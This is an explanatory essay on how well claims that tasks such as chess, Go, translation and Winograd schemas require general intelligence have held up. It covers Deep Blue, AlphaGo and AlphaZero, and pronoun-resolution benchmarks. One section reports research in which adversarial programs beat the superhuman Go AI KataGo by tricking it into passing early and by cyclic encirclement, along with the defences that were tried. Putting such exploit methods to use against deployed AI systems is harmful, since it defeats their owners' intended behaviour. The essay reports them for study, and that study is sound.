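# How reliable have claims been that mastering a task requires general intelligence?

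## What it means to say that a task requires general intelligence

General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of unrelated tasks, including new ones. People have a good deal of it, since the same person can drive a car, argue over a will and pick up an unfamiliar card game. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Many of the first AI researchers, in the 1950s and 1960s, expected to see AGI within a few decades, but most of what the field went on to produce was narrower. A narrow system can do one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess, and nothing unrelated. A general-purpose model is a single trained model that can do many unrelated tasks, such as drafting a letter, translating it and fixing a computer program, whether or not it counts as AGI. Such models became common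 only in the 2020s.

Throughout this history, people have argued that no narrow system could master some particular task. Chess was an early example, and others have included translation, conversation, original mathematics and predicting text. A requirement claim is any claim that a system must have general intelligence to master a given task. If such a claim is true, a machine's mastery of the task is strong evidence that the machine has general intelligence, but if it is false, that mastery may show only that someone found a good way to do that one task.

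### Where the word "AI-complete" comes from

Researchers call a task AI-complete when they think it is as hard as building general intelligence. The word copies "NP-complete", a term from the theory of computation. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it, in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all the rest. In a 1987 doctoral dissertation on daydreaming, Erik Mueller called it one more AI-complete problem and wrote that solving any one such problem would solve all the others. The corresponding claim about NP-complete problems is a theorem, but Mueller's claim about AI was a hunch.

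*AI-Complete*, by Alex_Altair and Costanza R, credits the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo with coining the term "AI-complete", and Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, dates the coinage to the 1980s. The evidence is thin, since Yampolskiy's source is an online encyclopedia. But the attribution fits with *Thinking About Foreign Policy* (1988) by Mallery, an early user of the term at MIT, who lists Montalvo in the acknowledgments among the people whose conversation shaped the work. Mallery argues in a single footnote that processing natural language is AI-complete because fully solving it requires fully solving artificial intelligence. In the meantime, Mallery expected successively better partial systems, with people rewriting texts into a form the machine could parse and less rewriting needed each time.

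Experience with expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules to a specialist field, made this plausible. Mallery describes systems of 300 to 15,000 rules that worked well where the field was small, unchanging and completely described. They failed suddenly in situations their programmers had not foreseen, a fault researchers called brittleness. Success in one field also did not carry over to the next, because each new field needed its own rules and shortcuts. Ordinary language can concern any field, so a language system built this way would need rules for everything. This is a very good argument against hand-written rules. To rule out every possible narrow system, it needs a further premise, that the only way to get broad knowledge into a machine is to make the machine intelligent. The troubles of expert systems could not establish that premise.

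Stuart Shapiro, in a 1992 encyclopedia article that Yampolskiy quotes, named four whole areas of research as AI-complete, for reasons of uneven quality. Shapiro argued that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, and therefore "a complete Natural Language system will also be a complete Intelligent system". This is a substantive argument, but the step from knowledge to intelligence is open to doubt, since an encyclopedia has the knowledge without being intelligent. Shapiro included knowledge representation and reasoning because he took the two together to be both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. He included problem solving because everything AI researchers study consists of problems, which is true almost by definition and doesn't help us decide what to conclude from a particular machine. He included vision only "if we take 'interpreting' broadly enough". A program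 that names the objects in a photograph has not interpreted it in this broad sense, though one that can explain why the people in it look embarrassed perhaps has.

The Jargon File, a long-running glossary of programmers' slang, calls a problem *AI-complete* if solving it requires building a human-level intelligence, so that it is "in other words, just too hard". Its examples are seeing and handling natural language as well as a human does. Such problems may look modular, but according to the entry, all attempts to solve them "so far" have failed because of the amount of context and "intelligence" they seem to need. The entry dated "so far" to 1991, and later versions changed the date to 1993 and then 2003 but left the rest of the entry alone. Repeated failures are decent evidence that a problem is hard, but much weaker evidence about what sort of machine will eventually solve it.

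Yampolskiy proposed a formal definition of "AI-complete" in 2012, modeled on the definition of NP-complete. By then, published conjectures had stretched the term to cover dreaming, foreign policy, working out which sense of a word a writer intends, and change management for biomedical ontologies. Alex_Altair and Costanza R observe that people mostly use it to convey that a problem is difficult. Someone who uses the term that way is not making a prediction.

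### Three readings of a requirement claim

When people say that a task requires general intelligence and intend it as a prediction, they can mean at least three different things, and a single machine can falsify one of them without affecting the others.

The claim can mean that any system that masters the task will itself be generally intelligent, which may be called the system reading. Shapiro's sentence about language is a clear example. Read this way, the claim is a prediction about the successful machine, and the way to test it is to give the machine an unrelated task.

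The methods reading comes from *AI-completeness* (Chow 2007), a message Timothy Chow sent to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. Chow calls a problem AI-complete if the methods used to produce something that solves it can also produce something that solves *any* problem requiring "intelligence". Chow pointed out that this differs from the usual notion in complexity theory, where a solver for one problem can also solve another once someone has translated the second problem into the first. On Chow's definition, only the methods have to carry over, and the first machine may be useless for anything else. Chow offered "Writing great novels is AI-complete" as a defensible example. This claim could be true even if the machine could only write great novels, provided that its makers could use the same techniques to build an artificial mathematician and an artificial lawyer.

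On the timing reading, the claim means that AI will master the task at about the same time as AGI arrives. The two need not be deeply connected. Someone might believe this only because both seem to need the same amount of computing power, or because both seem about thirty years away. This is the loosest of the three readings and, once enough years have passed, the easiest to check.

Few people who make these claims specify which of the three meanings they intend. Alex_Altair and Costanza R define a problem as AI-complete if solving it "is equivalent to creating Artificial General Intelligence", but "equivalent" could have any of the three meanings. Where the wording is ambiguous, it is natural to test the system reading first, since that is what saying a task *requires* general intelligence plainly means.

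### How a machine refutes a claim

Chow's example of a false claim is "Tic-tac-toe is AI-complete." Each of the board's nine squares is empty or holds an X or an O, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 positions, and a program can find the best move in each one by following every continuation to the end of the game. That program never loses but can't do anything else, so playing tic-tac-toe perfectly does not require general intelligence.

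Chow read the claim as one about methods. People know how to build a perfect tic-tac-toe player, Chow argued, but the methods give no clue how to build something that produces first-rate, original mathematics, so the claim is "*demonstrably*" false. Chow accepted for the sake of argument that first-rate mathematics is AI-complete, but the refutation works as long as mathematics is one of the problems that require intelligence. The claim also fails if it is read as one about timing, because computers have played perfect tic-tac-toe since the 1950s without AGI arriving.

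On the system reading, the claim is that every machine that masters the task is generally intelligent. One narrow machine that masters the task disproves this, no matter how many broader machines later master it too.

If the first machine to master a task is a general-purpose model, its success is consistent with the claim that the task requires general intelligence but does not prove it. The makers may have built a general model because it was cheaper, and someone else may later build a narrow system for the same task, perhaps by training it on the general model's answers. But the success does mean that no one can consistently hold both that the task requires general intelligence and that the model has none.

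The strength of the claim also matters. The Jargon File definition calls for *human-level* intelligence, which is more than breadth. A general-purpose model that handled language as well as a person but fell well short of people at many other tasks would refute the claim that language requires human-level intelligence, but not the weaker claim that it requires some general ability to learn.

All of this assumes that people agree the machine has mastered the task, and they may not. The logician Harvey Friedman had suggested, in Chow's paraphrase, that a team of grandmasters playing at the slow pace of postal chess could easily beat any computer. If so, nobody had yet shown that chess was *not* AI-complete. Chow conceded the point about postal play but expected that computers would need no significant new idea to master chess fully, and reasoned from Othello, a simpler board game. Othello programs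 had not searched the whole game, yet they easily beat people at any speed of play. Chow considered that enough, because the standard was to match the most intelligent human efforts, not to play perfectly. Chow also conjectured that no two-player strategy game simple enough for a person to follow is AI-complete. The conjecture covered Go, although the best Go programs at the time were, in Chow's words, "still hopelessly bad".

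A task should count as mastered when a machine reaches the level named in the original claim, such as beating the world champion, and neither side may change that level afterwards. If the claim named no level, expert human performance is enough. A later feeling that the task never required much intelligence should not affect this judgment, because people tend to stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. This tendency is known as the AI effect.

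### What to record, and the four verdicts

To score a claim that a task requires general intelligence, one needs to know who made it, when, and in what words, because paraphrase tends to turn "may need" into "needs". One also needs to know whether the author asserted it outright or only suggested it, and whether the author meant broad ability or a full human equivalent. Finally, one needs to know which system mastered the task and when, what else that system could do, and whether its methods carried over to unrelated tasks.

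The last of these is the hardest to judge, because the answer depends on how broadly we describe a program's methods. If we call them just "search" or "neural networks", the methods behind almost any program carry over to almost any task, but if we describe them in full detail they carry over to none, since no two programs are alike. A sensible test is to identify what was new in the system that succeeded where earlier ones had failed, and check whether people then used that new part to build systems for unrelated work. This is easy to judge for tic-tac-toe, but it may take years to become clear for a system that combines an old search procedure with a new way of learning.

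The timing reading needs a margin as well. Where the claimant gave none, ten years between mastery and AGI is a generous allowance.

Four verdicts then cover the cases. Three of them depend on what has happened since the claim:

| Verdict | System reading | Methods reading | Timing reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | A narrow system has mastered the task | Years after mastery, the methods have led to little beyond the task | More than ten years have passed since mastery, without AGI |
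| Compatible so far | Only general-purpose models have mastered the task | The methods have gone on to work for many unrelated tasks, or mastery is too recent to tell | Mastery is less than ten years old, or AGI came within ten years of it |
| Open | No system has mastered the task | No system has mastered the task | No system has mastered the task |

The table uses "general intelligence" in the broad sense. A claim that a task requires the full equivalent of human intelligence, as in the Jargon File's definition, is easier to refute, because it is false if a general-purpose model well short of AGI can do the task.

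The fourth verdict, too vague to score, is for claims that no machine's performance could ever disprove. Shapiro's inclusion of problem solving is one, since there will always be problems a machine hasn't solved. Chow's remark about great novels comes close. Chow names a task and a level, but readers can disagree for a century about which novels are great, so a skeptic could reject every candidate in good faith. To make the claim testable, a claimant would have to name a specific standard, such as winning a particular prize whose jury isn't told who or what wrote the books.

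## Case histories: chess, Go and other games

Mastery is easier to judge in games than in novel writing, because games have clear winners. Chess and Go are useful to compare because programs mastered them about twenty years apart, by quite different methods, and with different consequences for the rest of AI.

### What people expected a chess champion to prove

Early AI researchers worked on chess because they thought playing it well drew on general intelligence. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) that a successful chess program would force people either to admit that machines might think or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote an early chess program called NSS, went further in a 1958 paper, writing that anyone who devised a successful chess machine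 would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavor. Their claim is closest to the methods reading, since they hoped to find in chess the mechanisms people use to think about everything else.

Simon had also forecast, in 1957, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote that NSS had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves and that no program could yet play even amateur chess. He argued that people rely on three abilities that programs for digital computers leave out: a background awareness of things they are not attending to, a sense of what is essential, and a tolerance for ambiguity. Activities that need these abilities, he concluded, would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort". Many researchers took this to mean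 that computers would never play good chess. Dreyfus denied for decades that he had meant this, and in an interview for Hoekenga's *Mind over Machine* (2007), a history of computer chess, he described his remarks about chess as a plain report on the machines of the day. Those remarks were accurate, but his general argument was wrong if he meant it to cover championship chess.

The plainest claim that mastering a game requires general intelligence came from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in the 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter wrote that some programs might be able to beat anyone at chess, but they would not be only chess players. "They will be programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people, and liable to say that they were bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. Hofstadter reasoned that real intelligence depends on being able to step outside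 the system one is working in, and that nobody could confine a program with that ability to chess. Hofstadter labelled this a speculation and warned that it might change.

Garry Kasparov, the world champion, made the same inference in 1989 after beating one of Deep Blue's predecessors. He said that a computer that could beat the champion could also read the best books, write the best plays and know everything about history, literature and people. "That's impossible," he concluded, presumably meaning that no computer could beat the champion either.

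### How Deep Blue won

IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov by a single game in a six-game match in May 1997, after losing to him 4–2 the year before. Like nearly all chess programs, it built a tree of possible continuations: its own legal moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on. It could not follow the tree to the end of the game, so it stopped at some depth and scored each position there. It then worked backwards, assuming that it would choose the branch with the highest score at each of its turns and that Kasparov would choose the lowest at each of his. This procedure, called minimax, gives a score to every move available in the current position. Alpha-beta pruning saves much of the work. Once the program has found one reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it already has, it can ignore the other replies to that move.

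Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions a second on 480 custom chips. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) puts Kasparov's rate at two. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, who built the machine, also credit its heavy use of search extensions, which follow some lines of play deeper than the rest, and a complex scoring function (*Deep Blue*, 2001). The function weighed up to 8,000 features, most of them set by hand with advice from grandmasters. For instance, a rook scored higher on an open file than behind an enemy pawn, and lower still if another piece guarded the pawn. Deep Blue also had a library of 4,000 opening positions and a database of every ending with five or fewer pieces.

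People don't play this way. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found in 1938 that grandmasters examined no more possibilities than the players just below them, but the ones they examined were better. Yet even Kasparov, the best player in the world, mistook the output of Deep Blue's search for human judgment. In the second game he offered a pawn as bait, expecting a computer to take it, and when Deep Blue didn't, he suspected that a person had intervened.

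In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had already listed what Deep Blue could not do. It could not talk about poetry or learn. It could not even say what checkmate was, or whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. It could only produce "a next move of extraordinary quality". On the system reading, therefore, Deep Blue refuted both Hofstadter and Kasparov.

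Hofstadter had changed his mind about chess by February 1996, when Deep Blue had won only one game against Kasparov. He told a reporter, "My God, I used to think chess required thought." He now said that music and literature were different because they needed a soul. This shift was partly the AI effect, but Deep Blue was also evidence that a machine could play great chess without anything much like thought, and someone who had believed otherwise ought to have changed their mind about chess.

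### Whether Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense

Davis wrote the review between the two matches, so the statement that events had "thoroughly disproved" Hofstadter was about a year early. The review still defends Hofstadter. Davis argued that Hofstadter had really been writing about the ability to step outside a game and view it from a higher level, and Kasparov won in 1996 by doing that, finding where Deep Blue was weak and steering the games there.

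This defence can be tested for chess, and the 1997 rematch is evidence against it. Kasparov came with a plan for beating computers that relied on slow, blocked positions and indirect attacks, and he lost. One match is weak evidence, and Don Dailey, who had worked on a rival program, told Hoekenga that "anything could have happened". But Dailey also conceded that by 2007 chess programs were far stronger than people.

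Davis anticipated this, arguing that even if the next program won, a reasoner who can abstract has creative and adaptive powers "immeasurably beyond" those of one who can't. That may well be true, but no chess result could count against it, so it can't be used to defend a prediction about chess. Testing it would require a case where playing strength and the ability to adapt measurably diverged, which Go eventually provided.

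### Why Go looked different

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A player has about 200 legal moves on an average turn, compared with 35 in chess. The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), published two months after Kasparov's defeat, calculated that a machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half per turn to look seven moves ahead for each side, even with pruning. Searching that far would also help little, because Go has no equivalent of counting pieces to judge a chess position. Strong players look at a cluster of stones and sense whether it is "alive", meaning safe from capture, and programmers did not know how to put that sense into code.

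A 1997 newspaper article quoted the astrophysicist Piet Hut as saying that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go, "maybe even longer". In a 2016 piece reprinted in the Deccan Herald, the article's author called this the prevailing wisdom. The 1997 article also came close to claiming that mastering Go required general intelligence. According to the article, good play needed "the kind of intuitive knowledge that is the hallmark of human intelligence", and a computer victory over a champion would be a sign that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing".

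Bob Myers, who ran a website about Go, gave a similar forecast to the Taipei Times in 2006. He calculated that playing Go by the methods of computer chess would take about 10²⁷ times as much computing power, or roughly 90 doublings, which would take 135 years at 18 months each. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the method stays the same. David Stork, a specialist in pattern recognition, anticipated a different method in 2007, when he told Hoekenga that Go would need better pattern classification and "learning from playing lots of games". Stork also expected the result to shed light on human thinking.

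Progress came sooner than the more pessimistic forecasts had predicted. Some programmers turned to Monte Carlo search, in which a program plays out thousands of partly random games from each candidate move and favors the move that wins most often. They no longer had to specify what makes a position good. By August 2009 one of these programs, Fuego, could challenge a top professional on a small nine-by-nine board, though not on the full board. *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, an IEEE Spectrum article by Fuego's developers, says the program had no Go knowledge built in beyond the basic rules.

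### How AlphaGo and AlphaZero choose a move

AlphaGo, from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in a match made public in January 2016. Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, said in Smithsonian magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go* (2016) that he had expected to wait another five to ten years for such a result. That March, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1.

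AlphaGo kept the search tree but learned how to judge positions. It used two neural networks, mathematical functions with millions of numbers that are adjusted during training. The policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability, so the search can concentrate on a handful of promising moves. The value network estimates who will win from a position, so the search doesn't have to run to the end of the game. The policy network first learned to imitate strong human players, then improved by playing against versions of itself.

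AlphaZero, which followed in 2017, used no human games at all. It started from random play, with one network producing both kinds of output, and the same recipe worked for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, with a separate round of training for each. It chooses a move and learns from the game as follows:

1. From the current position, the program walks down the tree of moves it has already examined. At each position it follows the move with the highest value of Q + c·P·√N / (1 + n). Here Q is the average result the search has found for that move so far, P is the network's probability for the move, N is how often the search has visited the position, n is how often it has tried this move, and c is a constant.
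2. When it reaches a new position, it adds it to the tree and runs the network once, which gives probabilities for the next moves and an estimate of who will win.
3. It carries that estimate back up the path and updates the averages.
4. After hundreds or thousands of these visits, it plays a move that the search has tried often, usually the one it has tried most.
5. After the game, training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the choices the search made, and its estimates closer to the actual result.

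The formula favors both moves that have done well and moves that the search has rarely tried. Suppose c is 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times. Move A has an average of 0.50, a probability of 0.4 and 60 tries, so it gets 0.50 + 0.4 × 10/61, or about 0.57. Move B has an average of 0.45, a probability of 0.3 and only 9 tries, so it gets 0.45 + 0.3 × 10/10 = 0.75, and the search tries B next.

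The fifth step makes the program improve. A search usually finds better moves than the network does alone, so training the network to predict the search's results makes it stronger. The next search then starts from the stronger network.

The people who said that Go needed something like intuition were partly right, because the older programs lacked a learned sense of which positions are good. They were wrong that this sense had to come with the rest of human intelligence. AlphaGo could only play Go, so on the system reading it refuted the claim that Go requires general intelligence. Even so, *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of accounts of machine creativity, describes one of its moves against Lee, Move 37, as defying centuries of conventional wisdom. The newspaper's remark about a sign that AI was "beginning" to match the real thing was more accurate about timing. General-purpose models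 became common within the following decade, though AGI had not arrived by March 2026, ten years after the match with Lee.

### Weak players that beat superhuman programs

KataGo is a free Go program, trained much like AlphaZero and far stronger than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary played repeatedly against a copy of KataGo that did not change, and learned only from its own side's moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the replies, but had no access to the network's weights.

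Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on a technicality of the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, but none out of 1,000 after the researchers added a simple rule about when KataGo should pass. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program, which exposed a deeper flaw. The new adversary builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround them with a ring, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until just before it loses the whole ring.

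This cyclic attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to play well above the level of the best humans. When KataGo searched 10 million positions, which takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. The same adversary loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without a computer's help. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

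KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from cyclic positions. The original adversary stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the defended program searching 4,096 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then attacked later versions of that defence and tried two more. In one, attacker and defender trained against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained new attackers against each defence. One result in the table, the 27%, comes from *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary.

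| Defence | New attack | Positions the defender searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from cyclic positions, December 2023 version | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Same | "Gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from cyclic positions, May 2024 version | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
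| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same | Cyclic, from a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Same | Same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

With the defences, attacks took more computation to train, and some became less effective when the defender searched more. But each defended program learned to handle the rings it had trained against and then lost to rings of a slightly different shape, which a human player would have found no harder. The transformer also failed, so the older type of network is unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it.

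AlphaGo still mastered Go, since the claims were about beating human champions and it did that. But KataGo's flaw shows that a program can reach that level without something amateurs have, a general idea of when a group is surrounded. The flaw is also the best evidence so far for Davis's defence of Hofstadter, because a person who plays much worse Go than KataGo can understand the flaw and win, while KataGo keeps losing in the same way until someone retrains it. However, people had studied and played against KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them exploited the flaw before a machine found it.

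### Chow's conjecture, and what carried over

By the time of Chow's 2007 message, few people would have defended the claim that chess is AI-complete, and Chow advised anyone who still wanted to make such a claim to argue for Go instead. Chow conjectured that no two-player strategy game people can follow is AI-complete. Chow noted that this might seem surprising, because complexity theory places chess and Go in what seem to be harder classes than proving theorems of limited length. Those classes describe how the difficulty of perfect play grows with the size of the board, whereas Chow's standard was only to match people.

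Chow invited readers to invent a counterexample, a game that is easy to play but as hard to master as first-rate mathematics. On the system reading, the conjecture has held up very well. Narrow programs now beat the best people at chess, Othello, checkers and Go. Go was a real test because in 2007 nobody knew how to write a program that could do this. Narrow programs have also beaten strong players at games with hidden information. The philosopher John Searle told Hoekenga in 2007 that chess was mostly trivial because, unlike poker, it involved no guesswork. He did not say that poker required general intelligence, so his remark can't be scored as a claim, but a narrow program has since beaten professionals at poker too.

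Chow, however, defined AI-completeness by whether the methods carry over, and by that test chess and Go differ. Little of Deep Blue carried over. Its designers moved on to financial modeling and data mining, and IBM's later supercomputers were used for work on weather and nuclear weapons, but these projects inherited only fast parallel hardware. The chess chips and the 8,000 features were of no use to anyone else. Deep Blue's methods did not work even for Go, because chess programs rely on the limited branching of the chess tree, as John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, said in a remark reproduced in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*. At least in Deep Blue's case, this refutes the hope that a successful chess machine would expose the core of human thought.

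AlphaGo's developers called it a "stepping stone" to other kinds of AI, and the general technique it used to improve itself was indeed later used in them. In this technique, called reinforcement learning, a program tries things and training makes whatever earned a reward more likely. From 2022 companies used it on a large scale to make general-purpose language models give answers that people preferred, and from 2024 to train them on mathematics and programming problems. *AI Finds A Way* describes the same kind of optimization in many areas of science.

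How much Go research contributed to this is debatable. Reinforcement learning and deep neural networks are both older than AlphaGo. The general-purpose models also got most of their breadth from predicting huge amounts of text, which AlphaZero did not do, and AlphaZero's tree search has played a much smaller part in them. The lesson that did carry over was that a large network could train on its own attempts and surpass the best human players, provided that something could reliably score the attempts. In Go, the rules determine who won. A proof checker can score mathematics, and a set of tests can score programs less perfectly, but nothing comparable exists for a great novel. So on the methods reading, the record so far is compatible with the claim that Go is AI-complete, and Chow's conjecture is less secure on Chow's own definition than on the stricter-sounding one.

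## Case histories: translation, common-sense questions, images and conversation

People called translation, vision and conversation AI-complete more confidently, and for longer, than they did any board game, because documents, photographs and conversations can be about anything, whereas the rules of chess and Go fit on a page.

### Translation and the box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who worked on machine translation at MIT in the early 1950s, became the field's best-known critic. Bar-Hillel (1954) wrote in *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* that translating a novel well takes imagination, some creativity and knowledge of the author's culture. According to Time's *Translation Trouble*, he had given up hope of machines translating literature but not technical prose. Eight years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) had given up on technical prose as well and wrote that fully automatic translation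 would "never approach" the quality of a qualified human translator's work.

His main argument came in between, in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). It uses a short story in which Little John looks for his toy box, finds it and is very happy. The difficulty is the sentence "The box was in the pen." Bar-Hillel assumed that "pen" has just two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. Any competent reader picks the enclosure at once, but Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could do so, except by some trick that would fail on the next example.

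Readers can tell which meaning of "pen" is intended because they know roughly how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are, which they can't learn from a dictionary. The mathematician Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start the field of machine translation, had suggested that the meaning of any word could be determined from enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for an intelligent reader. He compared "The pen was in the inkstand" with "The inkstand was in the pen". The neighboring words are the same, so a program that only checks which words tend to occur together will interpret "pen" as a writing tool both times.

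Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that someone could put the missing knowledge into the machine. He called this "utterly chimerical", because the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, and even that would not be enough. Anyone who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on endlessly. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine infer what a person would in the same situation. Oettinger (1963), another early researcher on machine translation, broadly agreed with this critique.

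Bar-Hillel claimed that good translation requires broad knowledge and the ability to reason from it, and that machines would not have these for the foreseeable future. He did not use the term "general intelligence", but others concluded that translation requires it. As late as July 2022, Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* listed translation among the problems that may require general intelligence, because a translator has to follow the author's argument, know the subject and reproduce the author's intent, all at once.

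By then, the public had been using narrow translation systems for years. Google began moving its translation service to neural networks in 2016. These networks learned from enormous numbers of sentences that people had translated, and they could only translate. The next year, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and tested it first on translation.

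The results were fluent and often good enough to use. Bar-Hillel had allowed for this, conceding that a whole article might contain no sentence of the troublesome kind. But the specialized systems still did badly on such sentences. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 test that included a sentence about a gardener who used a shovel more than a rake "because it was poorly made". In German the shovel is feminine and the rake masculine, so a translator has to work out which was poorly made before choosing a pronoun. The translation systems in the test often got such sentences wrong, and they tended to choose the masculine pronoun.

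General-purpose models then overtook them. In 2024, human judges at WMT, the field's annual competition, put one such model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the top group for most of the language pairs they scored. Models like this handle the box-in-the-pen example correctly, but it has been in print for so long that it is no longer much of a test.

Bar-Hillel was wrong that no imaginable program could choose the right meaning, but his view of what good translation requires has held up better. His standard was the quality of a qualified translator, with nobody correcting the output afterwards. Narrow translators did not consistently reach that standard, and the systems that have come closest are general-purpose. The record so far is compatible with the claim that translating ordinary prose requires general intelligence. Whether translating novels requires it is probably still an open question,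 since readers disagree about what makes a translation great.

### Winograd schemas

Bar-Hillel's inkstand sentences use the same words to mean different things. In 2010 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test based on a similar idea. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern offered it as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. They objected that the Turing test rewards deception, that a program can dodge questions with jokes and small talk, and that judges can disagree about the same transcript.

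In their best-known example, a trophy "doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", and the contestant must say which object "it" refers to. The answer is obviously the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes it the suitcase. These pairs of sentences are called Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, who published the first one in 1972. A contestant sees only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. Any rule that ignores the changed word, such as "pick the noun nearest the pronoun", gives the same answer to both sentences, so it is right only half the time. Counting which words occur together shouldn't help much either, because trophies and suitcases can both be big or small. Levesque and colleagues concluded that the test was "Google-proof", and that doing better than guessing requires working out what is going on in the sentence.

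This was a claim about thinking and common sense more than about general intelligence. *What can go wrong with the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Davis, 2015) makes the link to general intelligence clearer. Ernest Davis, who had written most of the schemas, considered it extremely unlikely that statistical methods would solve them. If they did, he wrote, "I would be ready to believe that they suffice for intelligence generally." He meant that the methods would go a long way toward general intelligence, not that a program that could interpret pronouns would have all the intelligence of a person. That makes his statement an unusually clear claim of the kind Chow had in mind.

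Hofstadter, who had been wrong about chess, was warier this time. In a February 2011 email to Davis, he predicted that clever engineers would find brute-force tricks for this narrow type of problem without making progress on the problem of understanding.

For some years nobody found the tricks. In *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz describe the only contest held, in July 2016. Six systems attempted 60 pronoun questions, mostly from published fiction and nonfiction. The best scored 58%, after the organizers allowed for a punctuation problem in the input. A team needed at least 90% to win the $25,000 prize, so nobody reached the second round, which would have used Winograd schemas.

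Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, describes a conference panel in his October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The panel of well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers, one of which was Winograd schemas, where scores had recently been 50 to 60%. The forecast had about a year left when Yudkowsky wrote the essay, so it expired around late 2018. It held, but programs reached 89% on a version of the test soon afterwards, in June 2019.

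The systems that did it were language models. A simple way to use one is to write the sentence twice, with "the trophy" in place of "it" in one copy and "the suitcase" in the other, and see which copy the model gives a higher probability. In 2018 this kind of approach answered about 64% of the original 273 questions correctly. Vid Kocijan reached 72.5% in May 2019 by training a language model further on pronouns, and by November another team had reached 90.1%.

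Hand-built reasoning had failed for a different reason. Programs could do the reasoning, but nobody could give them enough knowledge by hand, which had also been the trouble with expert systems. Kocijan and colleagues mention a logic program that solved 84% of the questions when people translated each sentence into logic and supplied the background facts, but fewer than half when software prepared the input.

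### Finding and removing the shortcuts

Some of the questions contained clues that their writers had missed, but too few did to explain the scores. One schema describes a tree that crashes through a roof, followed by "I have to get it repaired" (or "removed"). People often write about repairing roofs and rarely about repairing trees, so a program can work out what "it" refers to without understanding the accident. Researchers found 37 such questions among the 273. A program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest at random would score only about 57%.

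But there could have been subtler clues. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, looked for them with an algorithm instead of by eye. They first paid people online to write about 77,000 questions in pairs, and kept the 53,000 that other people found clear and could not answer by word association. Then they filtered the questions as follows:

1. They trained a language model on 6,000 of the questions, set those aside, and used the model to turn each of the other 47,000 into a list of numbers.
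2. They trained 64 very simple classifiers, each on 10,000 of these lists chosen at random, and had each classifier guess the answers to the rest.
3. They gave each question a score, the share of those guesses that were right.
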